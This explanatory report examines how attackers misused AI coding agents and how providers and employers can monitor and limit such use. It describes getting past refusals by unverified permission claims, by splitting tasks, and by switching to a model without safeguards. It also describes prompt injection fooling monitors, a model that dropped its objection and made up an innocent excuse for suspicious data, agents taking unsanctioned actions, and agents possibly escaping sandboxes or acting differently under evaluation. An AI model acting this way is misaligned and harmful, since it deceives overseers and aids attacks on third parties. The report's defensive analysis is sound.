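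Cisco Talos studied a broader collection of logs from several coding tools. Hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online (Axios, *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026). In both sets of logs, unverified claims of permission were often enough to get the models' help. Talos also saw attackers succeed by splitting up the work. The operators of one automated attack framework had broken into a series of organisations, mainly in South-East Asia. No single agent in that framework held the whole objective, and Talos found little or no sign of refusals.

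In another case, someone with little programming knowledge gave a harmless reason for having a model build a tool that floods websites with traffic until they go offline. After the model had built it, the person complained that devices were failing to connect, which made the real purpose clear. The model then began to object, repeatedly and with increasing force. A sequential monitor would probably have flagged this conversation too, but at about the same time as the model objected, because the incriminating messages came after the code.

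In one case, the model already had some of the evidence that could have exposed an operator's false claim. The operator wanted to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model pointed out that the recipients had never signed up and described the plan as close to phishing. When the operator said the addresses belonged to former users of the site, the model withdrew its objection entirely, although the dataset names pointed to other companies' customers. It also made up an innocent explanation for the names. A monitor can't check who owns a company, but it could have compared the operator's claim with the files in the same project.

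The models refused some requests effectively. When an apparent novice asked a model to test one company's systems, it asked for a link to the company's reward programme for reporting security flaws, or for a written agreement. It also declined to change anything on live systems, whatever permission the user had. In a separate case, an apparently legitimate researcher supplied a detailed list of what a company had and hadn't authorised, and the model readily cooperated. These examples show that models can sometimes ask for the right evidence, although Talos's conclusion that safeguards "did not provide much protection" is fair for most of its cases.

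Talos investigators could not always tell whether an operator was a criminal. One set of 64 sessions belonged to a Portuguese-speaking security tester. Some of the work took place on a test version of a website, and the files included a report attributed to a security company. But the tester also had the model try about 1.9 million passwords on a login page. Talos found evidence on both sides even with the conversations, the files and plenty of time, so a monitor that has to decide within seconds is unlikely to do better.

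### What had already happened

The cases differ greatly in how they came to light, but in all of these the attackers had already achieved something:

| Case | What brought it to light | What the attackers had achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign | Suspicious activity detected by Anthropic | Break-ins at a few of about 30 targets |
| Russian espionage group | Anthropic's investigators | Theft of mail records from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 national identity records |
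| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Anthropic's investigators | Theft of more than a terabyte of data from one technology company |
| Intruder with the stolen copy of Claude Code | The owner of a hacked server | Breaches of at least 14 companies |
| Operator of the flooding tool | Logs exposed by accident | A working tool and apparent control of nearly 2,000 Android TVs |

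Published cases may overstate how often monitoring acts too late, because an attack that a filter stops at the first request makes an uninteresting case study. A company may prevent thousands of break-ins and publish only the ones that succeeded.

Still, the speed of the attacks leaves little time for human review. In one ShinyHunters case, the attackers went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A reviewer who opened a flag the next morning would have been too late to stop the first attack, and the second would perhaps have been half finished. But the same group also used one stolen key to an AI service for roughly three weeks, long enough for an account-level monitor to collect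 a good deal of evidence.

### Stolen accounts and several providers

Monitoring that gives established accounts less scrutiny can miss attackers who use a stolen key or a copied agent. The developer in the OALABS case had used Claude for months to design websites. Attackers broke into the developer's server on February 2, 2026, and copied it to their own on February 16. To Anthropic, it would have looked as if a customer with an ordinary history had started scanning other companies' systems.

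If a thief takes over a web designer's account and uses it to scan strangers' servers, the change in activity is a useful signal because such scanning is unusual for a web designer. But if the provider gave the account extra trust because of its age, the thief would benefit from that trust too. A ban would also cut off the account's owner, so the provider would do better to revoke the stolen credentials and warn the owner.

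In many operations, each provider also sees only part of the evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) describes an account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. The account's activity revealed a large, well-funded covert influence campaign whose operator used more than one company's model. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) lists other accounts that OpenAI banned, including ones whose users posed as law firms, US officials or a dating agency. Those users combined ChatGPT with other tools, such as social media accounts.

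CloudSEK, a security company, found one operator's entire home folder exposed on the internet. It contained Claude Code, Codex and two open-source agents, which the operator was running at the same time. It also held more than 12,000 records of hidden administrator accounts on WordPress websites. Anyone who searched the folder could see the whole operation, but Anthropic and OpenAI could each see only the traffic to their own models.

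A refusal can also move the activity out of a provider's sight. In one of the Talos cases, a model refused to look for weaknesses in apps on the messaging service Telegram. The operator argued with it for a long time, then switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work. The resulting agent copied one app's database, with details of more than 1,300 users. The refusal delayed the attacker but didn't protect the app's users. The first provider's records would show a successful refusal, and a provider that only counts refusals would never learn that the data was copied.

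### Why nobody knows the recall

A company's report on the attackers it banned doesn't show what share of all attackers it caught, because the report leaves out those it missed. For example, a company that bans 1,000 attackers in a year has caught 80% of all attackers if there were 1,250, but only 2% if there were 50,000.

Recovered logs can't provide the missing number, because they come from people who left a folder open to the internet or who put their tools on a stranger's server and lost them. They leave out more careful attackers and most people who type into a website, since the logs that Talos collected come from applications that save a record on the user's own computer. A fraudulent job applicant who asks a chatbot for a cover letter in a browser, for example, would probably never appear in them.

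The logs may also be incomplete. Talos found AI conversations on a server that an attacker used to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines, but nothing in the conversations connected the AI to the mining software. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* reports on another exposed server, where investigators found Claude Code among the attacker's tools. They had no access to the prompts, so they couldn't tell whether the attacker had misled the model or what the model would have refused.

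A provider could get a partial answer by combining the two records. If researchers recovered logs from 50 attackers, and the provider had flagged 20 of them before receiving the logs, its recall for that group would be 40%. Its recall for attackers in general would probably be lower, since people careless enough to expose their logs may also be careless in their prompts. The provider would also have to decide which of the 50 really were attackers, which can be hard, as the case of the Portuguese-speaking tester shows. Even so, recall for careless attackers would be much more informative than a count of bans.

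### What follows a flag

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what happens after a monitor flags a user for possible violence. Trained reviewers read the flagged conversation in context, along with any relevant earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. If a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI tells the police.

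*OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack* (Seal, 2026) reports that OpenAI banned a user's ChatGPT account, without telling the police, about eight months before the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Canadian police, the 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in the February 2026 attack before committing suicide. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Seal adds that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees debated what to do, with some urging the company's leaders to alert the police.

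In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and that staff reviewed it but did not identify the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the victims' lawyers dispute this. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them. British Columbia's government and the local school board also sued on September 21 and likewise allege that the company rejected its reviewers' advice, as Bereziuk reports in *Canadian province files lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting*.

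On either account, the monitor identified the right person eight months before the attack, which would count as a success in calculating recall. Better classifiers would not have changed the decision people made afterwards.

OpenAI also failed to detect the attacker's second account until after the attacker's name became public, even though it had a system for recognising banned users who return. A ban can therefore make a dangerous person harder to watch if they return under an account that nobody has connected to the first. Further warning signs appeared on other websites. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that the attacker had used a Roblox account in a game that encouraged virtual shooting sprees, and had posted elsewhere about an interest in mass shooters.

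OpenAI had legitimate reasons for caution. The company told CityNews that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that referrals raise privacy concerns. Suppose that one in 500 people who reach this stage of review would go on to attack someone. Referring all of them would mean 499 unnecessary police visits for each attacker, which seems justified to prevent a mass shooting. If the true figure is one in a million, the choice is much harder, and the police might stop taking the referrals seriously. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the company may not know either.

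OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referral. A user need not mention a target, a method and a time for the company to see a risk of imminent violence. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary also promised a direct contact with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds. She wrote that if OpenAI discovered the June 2025 account now, it would refer the account.

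Some of this work began several months before her letter, so apparently before the shooting. If the looser criteria were already in force by then, rechecking people banned under the old criteria might have led OpenAI to refer this account in time. Any provider that lowers its threshold could recheck its old cases the same way if it has kept the records.

These changes are voluntary. The Next Web (2026) pointed out in April that OpenAI could reverse them at any time and that Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats. In the United States, therapists may have to warn the potential victims of a dangerous patient. But Bryan Choi, a law professor quoted in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, says that a chatbot doesn't have the same "special relationship" with its users under current law.

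The same article quotes Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, who argues that only patterns across several sessions can reveal a credible threat. Finding such patterns would require more monitoring of private conversations. Other experts in the article worry that biased tools might flag members of minority groups more often, and that people might stop talking to chatbots about their mental health for fear of being reported to the police.

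Some responses are milder than a ban or a police visit. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* describes several that OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such conversations. If the user is a teenager, OpenAI plans to notify the parents. A pause does less damage than a ban when the flag is wrong, and it may give a troubled person less reason to open a second account.

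OpenAI now also reports more about its referrals. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests. Just over 200 referrals in a quarter is far fewer than the 126,597 reports OpenAI sent to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation from January to June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Those reports often involve material that is illegal in itself, so a reviewer can judge it without predicting what the user will do.

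One referral that OpenAI cites as useful shows how much can depend on that prediction. A 36-year-old Brazilian farmer allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies might make his messages look better or worse, and a court would need them to judge what he meant.

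## Whether an AI tool can serve as a security control

A security control is a measure that an organisation relies on to prevent, detect or limit a breach. Suppose the fraudulent job applicant gets the job and works with an AI agent that can read the employer's code and customer database. A permission rule that keeps the agent out of the payroll system prevents one kind of theft. An alert about unusually large downloads detects another. Capping downloads at 500 customer records an hour limits the loss if nobody reacts to the alert.

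An AI tool can contribute to all three, but a failure rate that is tolerable in one role may make it useless in another. An alarm that misses one theft in five still catches the other four, but a thief can get past a lock that opens on one attempt in five by trying repeatedly.

### Three tests from 1972

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Keeping outsiders away from the machines was no longer enough, because a malicious user might have a legitimate account and write their own programs. The Air Force's advisers proposed a "reference monitor", which compares every attempt to use a file, program or device with a list of what that user may do. A mechanism that does this has to meet three requirements:

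- It checks every attempt.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Commercial systems of the time failed these tests. The HIS 635 computer confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it lifted that restriction for most of the work its operating system did on the program's behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism didn't help, because it had at least 200,000 instructions, far too many to check completely.

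*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines "certify" as checking the accuracy, correctness and completeness of a protection mechanism. Completeness is the hardest of these to establish, since a test that finds no flaws doesn't prove that none exist.

Organisations that use AI often rely on the model's own refusals, on guardrails (filters and other restrictions a vendor builds around the model), or on a separate AI model that monitors activity. The table compares these with the cap on customer records.

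| Measure | Checks every action? | Safe from tampering? | Simple enough to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's refusals | No, only requests to that model | No, the user's text can influence them | No |
| Vendor's guardrails | No, only that vendor's traffic | Partly: users can't edit them but can try to mislead them | No, and customers may not see the detailed rules |
| AI monitor | Yes, if every action has to pass through it | Partly, for the same reason | No, though its owner may be able to fix the version |
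| Cap on records | Yes, if the database enforces it | Yes, if the agent can't change the setting | Yes |

### Actions that nothing checks

A model's refusal does not stop a programmer from copying the database by hand or switching to another company's model. Guardrails do not prevent this either, and they cover only the categories the vendor chose.

A rule in an agent's instructions can disappear partway through a task. Agents often compress their earlier context when it grows too long, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that they may lose important constraints as a result. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports the NCSC's interim advice that organisations may need to repeat critical instructions. A permission rule that the database enforces doesn't need repeating, because it doesn't depend on the agent's context.

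An AI monitor can pass this test if the organisation holds every tool call until the monitor approves it. However, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from four other countries, cautions that tools may act outside the monitored area. A monitor could approve a call to a backup program without seeing the files the program then copies.

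Ordinary permission checks can fail in the same way. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent keeps using permissions that the system checked at start-up. An attacker who takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent can then reach account-management functions that should require a new check each time.

### A judge that reads the suspect's writing

SQL injection, in which users typed commands into boxes meant for names or addresses, was once a serious problem for databases. Programmers solved it by writing the command in advance and leaving marked gaps for the data. The database treats whatever a user types into a gap as data.

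A language model has no such gaps, because it receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, writes for the NCSC that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data". For example, if a recruiter uses an AI system to score CVs, a candidate can hide an instruction in a CV, and the model may follow it and recommend an interview.

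An AI monitor has the same problem when it reads a transcript. The user may have no access to the monitor's code or settings, but wrote part of the text it evaluates, perhaps with the monitor in mind. A cap on records avoids this problem because it depends only on the number of records, whatever explanation the user gives.

Developers can train models to prioritise instructions and can mark untrusted text as data. David C expects such methods to reduce the risk of prompt injection but thinks there is a good chance that it will never be eliminated, and advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" it. Monitors can also rely less on what the suspect writes. In the tests described earlier, monitors that rated an agent's actions were far less vulnerable to injected instructions than monitors that rated the overall intent of the conversation.

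Simple programs can do some of this work without an AI model. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking whether a tool's output has the expected fields, data types and length. If a tool should return "true" or "false" but returns three paragraphs, a program can flag the output without understanding it.

### Test results that don't last

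Nobody can predict exactly which requests a large model will refuse by inspecting its billions of learned numbers, so an organisation has to test it. Even if the model refuses all 1,000 forbidden requests in a test, the result can't confidently rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, or 30 in 10,000 requests, because a model with that rate would still pass about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The calculation also assumes that future requests will resemble those in the test, but an attacker looks for requests that differ from them.

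The same prompt can also produce different results. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners attribute this to randomness in the model and to changes in its context or surroundings. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it complies at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

A small test can easily miss a problem, as an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed in July 2026. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. A tester who checked only one run, chosen at random, would have had a 92% chance of seeing no such action.

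Test results can also go out of date. A new model may refuse different requests, and a vendor can change its guardrails at any time. For example, an organisation that relied on Fable 5 refusing to look for software vulnerabilities would have lost that restriction by upgrading to Fable 5.1. Repeating the tests after every change helps, but the agencies warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

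Customers usually can't read a vendor's filtering rules to judge whether its AI tool can serve as a security control. The vendor has good reason to keep the details and thresholds of its filters private, since attackers would study them too. An organisation that runs its own monitor on an open-weight model can read the monitor's instructions and keep the same version for as long as it likes, but it still can't prove how that version will handle a request nobody has tried.

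### What the security agencies advise

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC issued interim advice on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. The NCSC says that built-in safeguards give baseline protection, but that attackers may bypass them and that they may be insufficient where the risk is high. In a passage that Turner quotes, it tells organisations "do not rely on prompting alone" and advises them to add technical and operational controls.

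CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners take the same position in the joint guidance they released on May 1. They tell developers to "avoid reliance on a single security mechanism". They also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, while acknowledging that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

The agencies refer readers to the "zero trust" architecture published by NIST, the US standards institute, for the surrounding controls. Under zero trust, a system authorises each request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network, which is close to the Air Force's requirement to check every attempt. For threats, the agencies point to OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses and ranks prompt injection first among attacks on applications that use language models. The agencies caution that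 OWASP's 2025 list focuses on the models and may miss some threats specific to agents.

None of this advice is a reason to switch off the safeguards. The NCSC suggests adding classifiers where an organisation could not accept the consequences of failure. It objects to designs in which a refusal is the only thing stopping a user from causing serious damage.

### Why imperfect detection is still worth having

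Spam filters, card-fraud detection and antivirus software would all fail the 1972 tests, yet few organisations would turn them off. A spam filter that catches 95% of junk mail leaves the user only a twentieth of it to delete. Its mistakes are usually minor, because the user can recover a legitimate message from the junk folder. A bank that suspects fraud can phone the customer to check. Missing a single piece of malware can be much more serious, which is one reason companies also keep backups.

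Zhang and colleagues make a similar case for AI. They argue that no complex software is free of defects, and that the randomness of language models rules out the formal guarantees that engineers can give for some conventional programs. Organisations should therefore expect attacks and monitor the whole application, much as security teams monitor laptops and servers. This is a good reason to have a monitor, but it isn't evidence that any particular monitor works well.

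Strict rules also miss some threats that only detection can catch. A reference monitor can check whether the programmer has permission to open the customer database, but it can't tell whether they plan to sell it. It also relies on users being correctly identified, and this employer has already accepted a false name. Distinguishing a thief from an honest colleague with the same permissions requires judging their behaviour, and an AI monitor can review far more of it than a person can.

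The comparison with spam and card fraud is weaker on feedback. People report junk mail that gets through, and cardholders dispute payments they didn't make, so those systems can learn from many of their misses. When an AI monitor misses a fraudulent employee, the company may never find out.

The value of a fallible monitor also depends on what happens after it raises a flag. In the first section's example, fewer than one flag in 100 was correct, so that monitor should lock accounts automatically only when the suspected misuse is very serious.

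ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes an NCSC framework for choosing which defensive actions to automate. The framework recommends finding the lowest-risk actions, which often means advising a person instead of changing a system directly. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, acknowledged that proving an action is low-risk still needs research.

### What a second monitor adds

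Two monitors that each miss 20% of attacks will together miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2) if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they miss exactly the same attacks. The number of false alarms also depends on how the monitors are arranged. The table uses the earlier batch of 1,000,000 sessions, 100 of them malicious, with a 1% false-positive rate for each monitor.

| Arrangement | Malicious sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision |
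|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One monitor | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Two independent monitors, either can flag | 96 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
| Two independent monitors, both must flag | 64 | 100 | 39% |
| Two monitors with identical errors | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

An organisation that must avoid missing attacks might let either monitor raise a flag, though this nearly doubles the number of false alarms. One that wants to lock accounts automatically would do better to require both to raise one, though it will catch fewer attacks. If both monitors make the same errors, adding the second costs money without changing the results.

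Real monitors will usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose neither monitor can recognise 15% of attacks, and each independently misses another 5%, which is 5/85 of the remainder. Together they miss

15% + 85% × (5/85)² ≈ 15.3%.

A third monitor of the same kind would reduce this only to about 15.02%. With three fully independent monitors, the figure would be 0.8%.

Two monitors built on the same model are likely to share errors, and so are a model and a monitor from the same company. Using a different model helps if the two make different mistakes, as Anthropic's linear probe and separate language models did. But when a malicious task is split into ordinary requests, even very different models may all miss it because the text doesn't contain the evidence they need.

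A security layer that uses different evidence from the AI tool is less likely to fail at the same time. AISI discovered its incident when its security team noticed unusual data transfers, and contained it within about an hour. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, notes that AISI credits human review and good security practice in its report with limiting the damage. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs.

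### Limiting the damage whatever the user intends

Some measures reduce harm without anyone having to recognise an attack. If an agent can copy at most c records an hour and somebody stops it after T hours, then

records lost ≤ c × T.

With the cap of 500 records an hour, a thief caught after eight hours has taken at most 4,000 records from a database that might hold 2 million. The cap applies equally to a criminal, a careless employee and a malfunctioning agent. If nobody ever notices the theft, it could continue for a working year of 2,000 hours, and the thief could take a million records. A monitor shortens the time before the thief is caught, and a cap lowers the number of records the thief can take each hour, so even a mediocre monitor is much more useful when there is a cap.

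Narrow permissions can rule out some losses. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an agent that installs software updates and can write to almost any file. An insider without special IT rights asks it to delete the firewall's logs along with a routine update, and the agent does so because its permissions allow it. Without write access to the logs, the agent couldn't have deleted them, however it interpreted the request.

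David C recommends that an agent have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. By that rule, an agent that reads CVs from strangers shouldn't be able to open personnel files or send job offers. A hidden instruction in a CV could still get a candidate an undeserved interview, but it couldn't do much else.

Isolation restricts what an agent can reach. The NCSC advises running agents in sandboxes and, where possible, blocking all network connections except those on an approved list. It ranks network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the model running locally. Each agent should also have its own identity and credentials that last only as long as necessary. A proxy can add a password to the agent's requests so that the agent never holds it. The NCSC warns that agents might find weaknesses in a sandbox and escape, so it recommends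 using several layers of isolation and checking the settings regularly.

A cap doesn't help when a single action, such as wiping a critical database, does too much damage. Organisations can require human approval for such actions. Saltzer and Schroeder call this a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is necessary. The agencies recommend approval for actions such as resetting systems and deleting critical records. They also say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, an instruction that misleads the agent about an action could also persuade it that the action needs no approval.

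Approval works only if reviewers pay attention. Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and one request a month is harmful. Over 20 working days, the reviewer sees 3,999 harmless requests and one harmful one, and will probably start approving them by habit. If only three actions a day are irreversible, asking about those alone cuts the number of requests to 60 a month.

These limits can get in the way of ordinary work. An agent with no internet access can't look up current documentation, and a cap that stops a thief may also stop a colleague with an urgent and legitimate reason to export data. The limits also protect only the systems where someone has set them up. The employer can restrict what its new programmer does with the customer database, but it had no control over the private chatbot account used to write the cover letter.

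## What an organisation would need to monitor its own AI use

An employer can keep records of AI use on its own systems, but it can't read the private chatbot account used to write the cover letter. Suppose it has 2,000 staff who each have about ten AI sessions a day, and one of those staff is the programmer hired under a false name. To notice if that programmer starts stealing customer data, the employer needs records of what the AI tools did and people with enough time to investigate alerts.

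### Finding all the AI in use

Approved chatbots are the easiest to cover, because staff sign in with a work account and the supplier keeps logs. AI features inside other software are easier to overlook. Google (2026) announced in June that Vault, its tool for keeping and searching company data, could apply retention rules to conversations in the Gemini app. The rules don't cover features such as "Help me write" in Gmail and Docs. In September, Google added logs for another product, Gemini Notebook (*Introducing comprehensive audit logs for Gemini Notebook in the Workspace Admin console*, 2026). An employer therefore has to check each product separately, even when one company supplies them all. Customer-management software may also contain agents. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* explains how to export a record of what its agents did, one session at a time.

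Whether a coding agent's sessions are logged can depend on how the user signs in. Anthropic has added its agents to the logs that business customers can download, according to *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. But its *Retrieve session transcripts* lists Claude Code sessions that are still missing, including those that use an API key or run through another company's cloud platform. There is a similar gap for programs that staff build themselves. Anthropic's log for API customers does not record interactions with the model, according to *Audit della Piattaforma Claude per la conformità API*. Enkrypt AI, a security vendor, notes that programs built on OpenAI's API don't appear in the logs for ChatGPT Enterprise.

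The employer can close these gaps with a gateway, its own server that forwards each request to the model and keeps a copy. The gateway can also log requests to models that the employer runs itself, like the one Hugging Face used to investigate its breach. For a model that runs on a single laptop, the employer has to rely on software that lists the programs on its machines.

Personal accounts are harder to monitor. Microsoft can record staff's use of AI services that the employer has not deployed, using browser or network tools designed to detect confidential information leaving the organisation. Microsoft charges for these records by volume, and they don't cover an employee's own phone at home.

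### What each record should contain

| Field | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Person | Who gave the instruction |
| Session | Which requests belong together, and when they happened |
| Model and version | Whether a rise in refusals followed an upgrade |
| Input and output | What the person asked for and received |
| Files | What the person attached and what the model read or wrote |
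| Tool calls and results | What an agent did and whether it worked |
| Data touched | Which databases or confidential documents, and how many records |
| Approvals | Who allowed a risky action, and what they knew at the time |

For example, a complete record might show that employee 4471 asked an agent at 14:02 to "tidy up the customer list", that the agent read 4,000 customer records and wrote them to a new file, and that nobody approved an export. An investigator who had only the request would not know that the agent had copied the records.

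The record should also include refusals and the rule behind each one. Zhang and colleagues recommend logging how a system decided to refuse a request or remove confidential details, because an update can disable a filter without anyone noticing.

The main suppliers' logs differ most in whether they include the text of conversations. In December 2025, OpenAI added logs of administrators' actions, sign-ins and use of its coding agent, Codex. Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* lists the log fields for AI features in programs such as Docs and Sheets.

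| Supplier and product | What the logs contain | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Enterprise | Prompts, answers, tool calls, text results, user and model | Images, PDFs, the model's reasoning, device details |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | Conversations, administrators' actions, sign-ins, Codex use | Programs built on the API |
| Microsoft, Copilot | User, time, files and their confidentiality labels, agent, model version, suspected jailbreaks | Conversation text, which Microsoft stores separately |
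| Google, Gemini in Workspace | User, action, program, time, network, device | Prompt text, which is not among the listed fields |

An employer also has to check its auditing and retention settings. Microsoft turns auditing on by default for large organisations but not for small-business licences. It can retain the text of Copilot conversations, but it retains text from many other AI services only if the customer has set up a policy to capture it.

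Even a detailed transcript can understate how much data an agent handled. By default, Anthropic cuts each tool input and each piece of text in a tool's result to 10,000 bytes. If each of the 4,000 customer records is 100 bytes long, the transcript would contain only the first 100. The employer can ask to raise this limit to about a megabyte, which would be enough for the whole list.

Anthropic also cautions that its transcripts cover only the exchange with the model, "not what occurred on the device". If an agent starts a program that copies files, the transcript contains the command and any output, but the copying itself appears only in the computer's own logs. Anthropic offers a separate stream of data on its agents that includes details such as the folder in use. An administrator has to set up a destination before any of this data is sent, and can do so centrally for all Claude Code users.

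Collecting the logs can also introduce gaps. A program that downloads Anthropic's transcripts typically requests every session that has been active since its last download. If each request starts exactly where the previous one ended, the program can permanently miss a session whose last message Anthropic was still processing. Anthropic therefore recommends overlapping the time periods and removing duplicates.

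### Joining AI logs to other records

Security teams usually collect logs from many systems in one place to search them together. The AI logs need to identify people in the same way as the employer's other records. Email addresses are poor identifiers. Anthropic's session records keep a permanent user ID, but the email address disappears when the user leaves the organisation or someone deletes the account. In Google's logs, a search for a user's old name finds nothing after an administrator renames them. The employer should therefore match every supplier's user ID to an employee number while the person still works there, since it may need to investigate them after they leave.

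With that number, an investigator can follow the programmer's afternoon across several systems:

| Time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 13:55 | Access log | Employee 4471 opens the customer database |
| 14:02 | AI log | An agent reads 4,000 customer records and writes a file |
| 14:20 | Data-loss tool | The same laptop uploads a file of that size to a private storage account |
| Same day | Work-planning system | Employee 4471 has no task that involves customer data |

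The model's provider has only the 14:02 entry, which could come from any programmer doing an export for a colleague. The employer can check whether anyone assigned the work, whether the programmer's role includes it and where the file went. No analysis of the prompts could supply these facts about purpose and authorisation.

The effect on an investigation can be large. The odds that a flagged session is malicious change with each new piece of evidence:

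new odds = old odds × (share of malicious sessions with the evidence / share of harmless sessions with it).

Suppose the odds that a session is malicious are 1 to 125 after a classifier flags it. If 30% of malicious flagged sessions are followed by an upload to private storage, but only 0.1% of harmless ones are, finding an upload multiplies the odds by 300. They become 2.4 to 1, or a probability of about 71%. Suppose instead that the investigator checks only whether a task required the export, and finds one. If 90% of harmless flagged sessions and 10% of malicious ones have such a task, the odds fall to 1 to 1,125. These percentages are invented, and an employer would have to estimate its own, but even rough estimates show which records are worth joining.

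Agents make it harder to trace activity to a person because several people may use the same one. Microsoft's records include an ID for the agent as well as the user. If an agent works overnight under its own account, the employer needs to record who started it or set its schedule so that investigators can identify that person.

### From a fixed rule to a person's decision

The analysis should begin with the cheapest and most predictable checks, such as a fixed rule that blocks any prompt containing a password or more than 50 customer numbers. Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes "inference hooks", which send each prompt they cover to the employer's own security server, which can block it before the model processes it. Transcripts arrive only afterwards, usually within minutes, so they suit slower analysis.

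Rules can also check whether users had permission to read the documents the system retrieved for them. Zhang and colleagues suggest recording which documents the system retrieves for each user's question, so that they can be compared with that user's permissions. They also recommend looking for unusually broad searches, which may be attempts to retrieve as many documents as possible.

A classifier then scores sessions that break no rule. For agents, it should judge mainly what the agent did, because Pramod and colleagues found in tests that this was much more reliable when someone had planted instructions in the material the agent read.

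For each session the classifier flags, a language model writes a short summary of what the user wanted, which data the agent touched and what it did with them. The summary should cover the whole session and quote the relevant lines so that a reviewer can check it. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues) found that checks on single steps missed insider misuse that a check of the whole plan caught, although a case counted as misuse only if the plan check had flagged it.

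The employer would next compare the activity with the person's own history and with that of colleagues in the same role. Scanning other companies' servers was a warning sign when it came from the web designer's stolen account, but it may be routine for a security engineer. The employer could also keep a list of what each person has obtained over time, as Isak and Dressman's monitor does, but only for projects where the combination would be unusual for the job.

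A human reviewer then gets the summary, the history and the joined records, and can dismiss the alert, ask for an explanation or pass the case to an investigator. For a strange export, the simplest response is often to ask the programmer's manager whether they requested it. If data are still leaving, the security team should first block the transfer and suspend the login. It should also contact the employee by phone or in person, because someone else may be using the account.

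### How much reviewing this creates

The 2,000 staff produce 20,000 sessions a day. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of them, it raises 100 false alerts. At ten minutes each, these take about 17 hours to review. A reviewer can perhaps do six hours of this work a day, so the employer would need nearly three full-time reviewers just to dismiss false alerts.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Hours of review a day |
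|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 400 | 67 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 17 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 3.3 |
| 0.05% | 10 | 1.7 |

If one session a day is malicious and the classifier has 80% recall, reviewers see a real case on four days out of five, among about 500 false alerts a week, which is the 1 to 125 ratio used above. One malicious session a day is a pessimistic assumption for a company of this size. With one a month, reviewers would dismiss about 2,500 false alerts for each real case, and they would probably stop reading carefully long before they reached it.

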